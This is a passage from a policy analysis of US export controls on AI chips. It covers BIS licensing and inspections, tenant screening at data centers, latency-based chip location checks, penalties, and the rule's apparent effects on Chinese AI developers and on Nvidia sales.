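The manufacturer will probably start by checking the buyer's name against US lists of restricted companies. Software does this quickly but is much less useful for tracing owners. *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Parker Poe, says no commercial screening tool can add up the stakes that companies on different US lists hold in a buyer. It adds that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may make it illegal to obtain the ownership data.

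That analysis concerns the suspended Affiliates Rule, but a seller checking for a Chinese parent company under the headquarters rule needs much the same data. BIS has warned of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025). It said that sellers should investigate further in such cases and that they remain liable for illegal sales.

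Even a careful seller mostly sees documents the buyer chose to provide. A front company can have a real office and a real lease and lie only about where the servers will go.

### Review by the agencies

BIS processed about 30,500 license applications for all kinds of goods in 2025, taking 62 days on average. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* says this was well within the 90-day limit and close to the 2024 average of 60 days. The average in 2023 was 38 days.

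The average covers only the applications that BIS finished, so an application still pending after a year does not raise it. Exporters describe much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 survey, 56 percent of respondents reported reviews averaging more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with the worst delays may have been the most likely to respond. Industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* are closer to the Malaysian buyer's case. They show that licenses to send chips to allies such as Japan and Canada took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025.

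In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely and that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, was slowing decisions by reviewing large numbers of documents himself (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also linked the delays to the Commerce Department's loss of about 20 percent of its staff, a figure that isn't specific to BIS. A bipartisan bill would direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days and would order an audit of its reviews (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*).

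A long review is not necessarily thorough, because reviewers learn nothing more about the buyer while an application sits untouched for six months. The best way to expose a front company is to visit it before the chips leave, which BIS calls a pre-license check. BIS carried out 54 of these worldwide in fiscal 2025, or roughly one for every 565 applications. Reviewers would therefore almost certainly judge the Malaysian company on its paperwork and whatever US intelligence agencies know about it.

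### Inspecting the servers after they arrive

Once the manufacturer has its license, the servers go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. BIS analysts look for suspicious shipments in records of exports from the United States, among other sources. But this shipment would not normally appear in those records, so the license may be the main reason BIS knows about it.

BIS can then send someone to see the servers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how these visits work:

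1. An analyst in the United States picks a shipment that looks risky.
2. BIS notifies the foreign government or the company and arranges a date, often through the US embassy.
3. An officer visits the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The analyst recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision. "Unfavorable" means signs of a violation. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company.
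5. After either of those ratings, the analyst puts the company on an internal watch list. An unfavorable rating should also lead to an investigation.

The auditors found problems with the first step. Analysts searched millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One analyst looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most analysts did not know about BIS's guide to choosing targets or did not use it.

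The second step gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers. Officers would be harder to fool if they checked serial numbers and asked to see the machines running, but they would need a list of the serial numbers and enough technical knowledge to use it.

BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, including the 54 before shipment. Officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of them. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists eleven such positions, while Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 in July 2026. The page may be out of date, or the larger figure may include other staff. BIS's *ECO* page for Singapore and BIS's *ECO* page for Dubai give the countries that matter most for AI chips:

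| Post | Countries it covers |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand |
| Dubai | The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Egypt, Jordan and several others |
| Hong Kong | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Beijing (two officers) | China, South Korea |
| New Delhi | India, Pakistan |
| Frankfurt (two officers) | European Union countries, Switzerland |
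| Istanbul | Turkey |

According to the website, one officer in Singapore covers four of the five countries that BIS named in November 2026. No office is responsible for the fifth, Brazil. BIS also has officers in Taipei and Helsinki.

BIS verified 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Critics often cite how few shipments BIS inspects, but this rate somewhat overstates the problem because most of those exports were ordinary goods that didn't need inspection. Large AI clusters are easier to check because they are in far fewer places. Malaysia has 117 data centers, and BIS could visit each once a year with about 6 percent of the checks it already does. Resellers would be harder to check because they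 can keep a few servers in any warehouse.

### From a failed inspection to a fine

BIS has often failed to follow up on its own inspections. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of the 642 post-shipment checks BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024 were still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. BIS's managers learned of this from the auditors. The case management system cannot flag overdue checks, and BIS plans to replace it rather than add that feature.

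The Russia audit found similar lapses. Of 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 132 came back unfavorable or unverified. BIS never added 15 of the companies with unverified checks to its watch list, and took almost two years to add another. In a sample of 157 checks, 111 lacked supporting records in the central system. Neither audit covered AI chips in Malaysia, but the same unit and the same software would handle a failed inspection there. BIS has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

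The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General says investigating and closing a case generally takes four to five years. By then, a diverted H100 would have spent most of its useful life in China. BIS can add parties to the Entity List in the meantime, but according to Warren's letter, it added none between October 9, 2025 and late July 2026, and reportedly declined to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

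The maximum civil penalty BIS can impose is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount of about $374,000, whichever is higher. A willful violation can also bring up to 20 years in prison. David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that the financial penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", and that the fixed amount for arms export violations is about $1.2 million.

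A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a reseller earns an extra 50 cents on every dollar of servers it diverts. A fine of twice the transaction's value outweighs that gain only if the chance of having to pay it is above 25 percent:

0.25 × 2 = 0.5

Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists together find about 25 percent of chip smuggling, and few of the cases they find end in a maximum fine. The threat of prison is a strong deterrent for someone in California, but a much weaker one for someone who can stay in China.

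Seagate, an American hard drive maker, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei, the largest stand-alone penalty in BIS's history. Applied Materials' $252 million penalty is the second largest, and BIS's share of the Cadence penalties was $95 million. All three companies have valuable American business to protect, and none of the cases was about smuggling AI chips through a third country.

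BIS describes 2025 as a dramatic improvement, with $324 million in civil and criminal penalties compared with $16 million in 2024. Much of the increase comes from a few big cases. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 53 civil actions worth $108 million. The 52 actions other than the Cadence case averaged about $250,000. BIS also counted 65 criminal convictions, but these include people who smuggled guns to Mexico or exported stolen cars.

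### More money and more officers

The administration agrees that BIS is too small. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, said its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked Congress for a large increase:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

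BIS's total budget would rise from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* says the plan includes 290 more agents and 38 engineers who could determine whether a product needed a license and testify in criminal cases. At the current pace of about 65 checks a year per officer, 65 officers abroad could do more than 4,000 a year.

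Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves through fines. BIS's enforcement unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, which seems to support his claim. But an officer in Singapore who spends a year visiting warehouses may prevent a lot of diversion without bringing in any fines. If BIS has to justify its budget through fines, it will have a reason to pursue large American companies instead of doing this kind of work.

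More money may not solve the problem quickly either. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed, even though its funding had roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585. Several of the failures in the inspector general's two reports came from missing procedures and old software, which more inspectors would not fix.

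### Finding a tenant's parent company

Even if the 125 servers are in Malaysia, where they should be, the inspector still has to find out who is renting them, because the data center control of November 2026 depends on where each customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

A data center operator can ask a new customer for its registration documents and a list of shareholders, and repeat the request for each shareholder that is a company until it reaches the people who own them. This works if the customer is honest. If a Singapore customer belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands, where shareholder registers are not public, the operator has to rely on what the customer tells it. It can look for signs of a link to China, such as payments from a Chinese bank or engineers who log in from China, but a customer can hide both.

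Resellers also make it harder to identify who is using the chips. A Singaporean cloud company that rents 800 H100s from a Malaysian operator and sublets them may not want to tell the operator who its customers are, because the operator could then offer them a lower price. The operator could require this information in its contract or have an outside auditor check the customer list.

The test also has a gap. A company that really is headquartered in Singapore but is personally owned by a Chinese citizen may have no parent company in China. On the wording that Morrison Foerster describes, renting to it would not seem to count toward the threshold, even if its owner passes everything it develops to a business in Shenzhen. An operator that knew about such an arrangement would be unwise to rely on this gap, because the rule also covers computing power provided "for" a Chinese company.

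The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use licenses to make operators do more. Its January 2026 policy for H200 sales to China requires buyers to screen their customers rigorously to prevent unauthorized remote access. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says this screening should catch parties that are on US prohibited lists or have ties to foreign militaries. BIS could put a similar condition in the Malaysian company's license and ask for the screening results.

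### Counting what a tenant uses

The operator must also work out how much computing power its Chinese customers get. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. Suppose an invoice shows that a Chinese developer used 432,000 H100-hours in a 30-day month, which has 720 hours. The same invoice fits two very different patterns:

- 600 chips for the whole month (600 × 720 = 432,000), with a combined TPP of about 9.5 million
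- 1,200 chips for half the month (1,200 × 360 = 432,000), with a combined TPP of about 19 million.

The first is below the threshold of 12 million and the second is well above it. To tell which is true, an inspector needs the log of the software that assigns jobs to chips, with times and customer names. If the customer has a contract for 1,200 chips but uses 600, the contract matters too, because BIS could reasonably say that the operator provides all 1,200.

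For linked data centers, the inspector would need these logs from every site, along with network plans showing how the sites share work and copy data. Sites in Johor and Jakarta may belong to different subsidiaries and keep different records, and an inspector may have permission to visit only one.

The operator produces all of these records and could alter them. An inspector can compare them with bank payments, which are harder to fake, and with electricity bills, which show roughly how heavily the chips were used but not by whom. Checking all this takes an accountant or a software engineer several days, whereas an officer can count servers in an afternoon.

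### Locating a chip by its response time

An electronic check could show whether a chip is still in the right region without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

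maximum distance = round-trip time × 300 ÷ 2

If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometers of the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light. The true limit is nearer 400 kilometers, since signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds over any connection.

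A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip has not gone to China. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy. Servers have to be fairly close to the chips they check. In northern Vietnam, for example, a 4-millisecond reply would not show which side of the Chinese border a chip was on.

Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 that lets data center operators monitor their chips. According to reports at the time, it could estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, starting with the Blackwell generation. Smugglers will not install it by choice, so it would help mainly if BIS or Nvidia made it a condition of sale. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. These devices can track a shipment to its first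 destination but are easy to remove once found.

The main security objection is that any feature that reports to an outside server gives hackers something to attack. In August 2025, Nvidia argued strongly against building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips. That is a good argument against a switch that can disable a data center, but a weaker one against a location check, which only has to respond to a query. The check's security still depends on keeping its key secret. A smuggler who extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could put it in a computer in Johor, which would then respond to the check in the chip's place.

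Buyers may also dislike being tracked. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking features in the H20 chip, and a Malaysian or Emirati buyer might have similar doubts about telling an American company where and when it runs its chips. A system could ease this concern by reporting only whether each chip is in an approved area, but it would not work for data centers that keep their chips offline for security.

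### Pings and visits

Electronic checks are cheap enough to run on every chip every day, while BIS would have trouble visiting even the largest sites more than a few times a year. But a successful check doesn't show who is renting the chip, which someone can learn only by reading contracts and usage logs, so electronic checks don't help control remote access.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism, so Commerce might be able to choose visits as the only mechanism. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not require surprise. An owner who knows the date can borrow or move servers before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to BIS's current practice of arranging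 visits in advance. Surprise visits would need the host government's consent, or a license condition that requires the buyer to let inspectors in.

The same version would require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when someone had tampered with it. This is probably the best use of electronic checks. If 124 of the Malaysian company's servers respond and one has not responded for a month, an officer knows which one to ask about.

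### Is a license worth having if nobody checks?

Skeptics of country-wide licensing can make a strong case from BIS's record. The agency visits almost no buyers before it approves a sale, so the license process mainly tests whether an applicant can produce convincing documents, which a professional smuggler can do, and honest buyers wait for months. The 2018 Act also forbids BIS to charge an application fee, so each new license requirement adds work without adding money and leaves less time for every other case.

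Supporters can answer that a weak enforcer needs licensing more than a strong one does, because licensing makes the buyer come forward, name a site and accept conditions before it gets any chips. Without licensing, BIS has to find a suspicious sale among millions of records, work out what the seller knew and spend years building a case. BIS can also make the buyer pay for outside auditors and location checks, much as its January 2026 policy requires independent laboratory tests of chips bound for China.

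The supporters' argument seems stronger for large data centers, which are few enough for BIS to visit before approving a license. BIS is unlikely to visit a reseller ordering four servers, and the reseller may no longer exist by the time anyone notices that the servers are missing.

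## What restricting intermediary countries changes for China and the United States

Supporters of controls on intermediary countries predict that closing third-country routes will slow Chinese AI developers, while opponents predict that the controls will push those countries toward Chinese chips. As of December 9, the November 2026 rule had been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time to measure its effect on a finished AI model or on a country's choice of supplier. The evidence so far is a few market signals, Chinese companies' forecasts, and the record of direct US chip sales to China since January 2026.

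### Chinese companies' computing power abroad

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that rented overseas chips make up about 23 percent of China's AI computing power in 2026 (cited in Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). The institute published its study in October, before the rule, and thought the share could reach about a third by the end of 2027.

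About two-thirds of this overseas demand is for data centers in Southeast Asia:

23% × 2/3 ≈ 15%

Roughly 15 percent of China's computing power is in the region where BIS now requires licenses for four countries. Another 8 percent is elsewhere, where the separate control on data centers with Chinese customers still applies.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, seems to be the largest user. DayOne, a Singapore data center company, got 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance (황 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). Chinese banks have pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 percent, of a loan to ByteDance of almost $30 billion, reportedly meant for data centers in Southeast Asia. Some of this capacity probably runs TikTok's recommendations, which the November rule exempts. But the *Financial Times* reported in November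 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba also trained AI models on Nvidia chips in the region.

Smaller developers also rent chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, relied heavily on overseas Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips through European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). An early version of BIS's country list reportedly included Norway, but the final one has no European country, so Moonshot would face only the data center control in Europe.

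If all the rentals stopped, China would lose 23 percent of its total computing power. Assuming that total doubles every year, the loss would set China back by about four and a half months. The damage to training could be greater, because the rented chips include Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Washington has never approved for sale to China.

### Early signs

In the clearest reaction so far, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center the week BIS announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The number of chips is not public. At the late November rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, a recent Blackwell chip, $150 million would rent about 2,400 of them for a year. That is about seven times the number of B200s a data center can provide to Chinese companies without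 crossing BIS's threshold.

Rental prices have also fallen. The B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October, and the price dropped 7 percent in under four weeks, according to Liquid Compute index figures in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The index company's chief executive said Asian data centers with spare capacity were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, 2026).

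The fall in price is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, but Chinese companies had been trying to secure overseas capacity in the days before the rule, which may have pushed prices up temporarily. If American companies take over the capacity, the rule will help them as well as hurt their Chinese competitors.

Some other signs of a chip shortage in China are weaker evidence, because the shortage began before the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July because it lacked computing power, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). In November, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly cut off long conversations and capped daily use for non-paying users (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Both companies could have run short simply because their models were popular.

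### What Chinese companies expect

The effects on new models are all forecasts:

| Company | Forecast | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | The gap between major releases grows from 6 months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing power | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Z.ai | Its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, slips from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | An unnamed person familiar with the matter |
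| Tencent | Its next Hunyuan model takes longer to train, but its cloud business sees no effect | Executives on an earnings call |
| Alibaba | Cloud growth slows from 53 percent to between 30 and 45 percent, then recovers by 2028 | The chief executive on an earnings call |

Moonshot's forecast is the most dramatic, but it assumes a complete loss of access, which the November rule does not impose. BIS will review licenses for larger rentals case by case, Moonshot can still rent up to 757 H100s from each unconnected data center, and the rule does not seem to cover data centers in the United States. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, might also have taken more than six months anyway, because it was supposed to be much larger than K3 (Chen 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

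A longer interval would matter even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose that American models improve steadily and that Moonshot is three months behind on the day of each release. Its lag then grows until the next one:

- With releases every 6 months, it is 6 months behind on average (3 + 6 ÷ 2).
- With releases every 12 months, it is 9 months behind on average (3 + 12 ÷ 2).

Moonshot could reduce the difference by releasing smaller updates in between. Z.ai did something similar in late November when it released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5 is supposed to have. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size.

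Tencent's strategy chief said its cloud business mostly runs finished models, for which it needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. On training, however, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would delay the next Hunyuan model. Executives usually want to reassure investors, so Lau's admission about training is more convincing than the claim that the cloud business will be fine.

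Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was too early to know how the rule would affect the company's Qwen models. He said Alibaba's own chips can already train very large models, but he expects production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028. Until then, Alibaba may not have enough of these chips.

### The other reason Chinese models may slow down

Chinese developers are still close to the leading American companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI found that models whose weights anyone can download were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that they were three to six months behind, according to The News International's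 *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

The small gap gives skeptics reason to question what four years of chip controls have achieved. The gap is small partly because the controls left developers like Moonshot free to rent American chips abroad. Chinese companies have also used distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one, which reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. In September, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

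American companies have been blocking distillation more effectively, so Chinese developers are losing access to it just as BIS restricts their rentals. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag could grow to nine months if they lost distillation completely, but that estimate does not include the effect of the November rule. GLM-5.5 was late before the rule, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. Only its possible further delay into 2027 is due to the chip restrictions.

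If the gap widens in 2027, the rule may not account for the whole change. Comparing companies would give a better estimate of its effect. A developer that had rented many chips abroad but distilled little should fall behind mainly if the rule works. However, developers have little reason to disclose how many chips they rent abroad or how much they distill.

### Will intermediary countries buy Chinese chips?

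The offers of Chinese AI chips reported in 2025 were small. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware, but her office soon withdrew the announcement. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips but had not completed a deal. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China.

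These episodes came before the November rule, so they can't show how Malaysia or Thailand will respond to it. But they suggest that Huawei had few chips to spare. An offer of a few thousand chips is also far too small to replace Nvidia in a country with more than 100 data centers.

Performance is another obstacle. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT and the Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, about 55 to 75 percent below the H100's. A data center would need roughly 2,200 to 4,000 of these chips to match 1,000 H100s, not counting any performance lost by connecting more of them. The extra chips would take more space and usually more electricity, and the operator would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips.

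In the short run, the November rule probably makes Chinese chips harder to get in Malaysia because it raises demand for them in China. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are reconsidering their 2027 budgets for Nvidia hardware, and Tencent may move up to half its spending to Chinese suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending* (2026). AI chip designers also compete with makers of phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's largest chip foundry. Beijing would have little reason to let chips go to Johor while its own developers are short of them.

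The opponents' prediction is more plausible for 2028 than for 2027. Lau expects the controls to "speed up" the development of China's chip industry, and large guaranteed orders from Tencent and Alibaba would help. If Chinese foundries expand enough to meet domestic demand, Huawei could offer large volumes abroad at low prices. BIS's warning that using Ascend chips anywhere may violate US rules would still deter some buyers, especially those that also want to buy from Nvidia.

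The first big users of Chinese AI chips abroad might be Chinese companies. Alibaba plans large investments in foreign data centers, and BIS presumptively denies licenses to supply them with Nvidia's top chips. Alibaba could install its own chips instead. Export figures would then show Chinese AI chips arriving in Malaysia, although no Malaysian company had chosen them over Nvidia's. For now, operators in the region seem more interested in finding American customers for the Nvidia chips they have.

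### What Washington agreed to sell to China

Under a January 2026 policy, BIS reviews some direct sales to China case by case. The policy covers chips that were already on sale in the United States and have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The seller has to arrange the laboratory tests, stay within the volume cap, and certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence use and that the sale will not delay orders from US customers or use foundry capacity needed to make their chips.

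The volume cap limits sales to China to half of what US customers have received of the same product. This is looser than it may sound because the Bureau of Industry and Security counts all US shipments since the product first went on sale. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers since 2024 (an invented figure), it could sell 500,000 to China, even if Americans had since moved on to newer chips. Chinese buyers could then have a third of the two countries' combined H200s.

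BIS also tried to control remote access to these chips. The seller must list the intended cloud customers that are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are based there. If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must verify that the buyer will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS has no similar control on models trained in Malaysia, since it dropped its general restriction on model weights in November. But it would have great trouble checking whether a data center in China follows these rules.

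Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Assuming a price of $25,000 a chip, that would be 96,000 H200s. Measured by processing speed, they would provide a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved into China in all of 2025.

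Nvidia then stopped shipping these products to China and left them out of its forecast, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17, without giving a reason. The sales were only 2.1 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, according to 黃 (2026), in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*, and the company still expects revenue to grow to about $130 billion in the following quarter. Losing direct sales to China therefore costs Nvidia little at the moment, though it could lose a much larger market in the long run.

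### Whether those sales undercut the controls

Critics of the November rule can point out that Washington let Nvidia sell perhaps 96,000 H200s to China in three months, then told a Malaysian operator that it needs a license to rent 758 to Chinese companies. Rented chips are arguably safer than sold ones, because an operator in Johor can still cut off a customer. Malaysia and Thailand could fairly ask why they should bear the burden of keeping chips from customers that Washington let Nvidia supply directly.

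The permissive policy on direct sales and the stricter policy on intermediary countries fit together better if the aim is to hold China to older chips. The January policy allows direct sales of chips up to about the level of the H200, while Moonshot was trying to rent newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Without controls on intermediary countries, the limit on direct sales would do little to hold China to older chips, because Chinese developers could use newer ones over the internet. They would also have less reason to buy H200s on BIS's terms, which include a 25 percent tariff paid to the US government.

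That argument justifies withholding Blackwell chips, but the November rule also covers rented H200s. BIS reviews large rentals case by case, much as it reviews direct H200 sales. The presumption of denial that Chinese-owned data centers abroad still face for H200s is harder to defend.

BIS could fix this inconsistency by applying the January conditions to those data centers too, or by returning to a presumption of denial for direct sales. Which is better depends on whether selling H200s to China is wise. Nvidia's halt has made the inconsistency less important in practice, but the policy is unchanged and AMD's equivalent chips still qualify.
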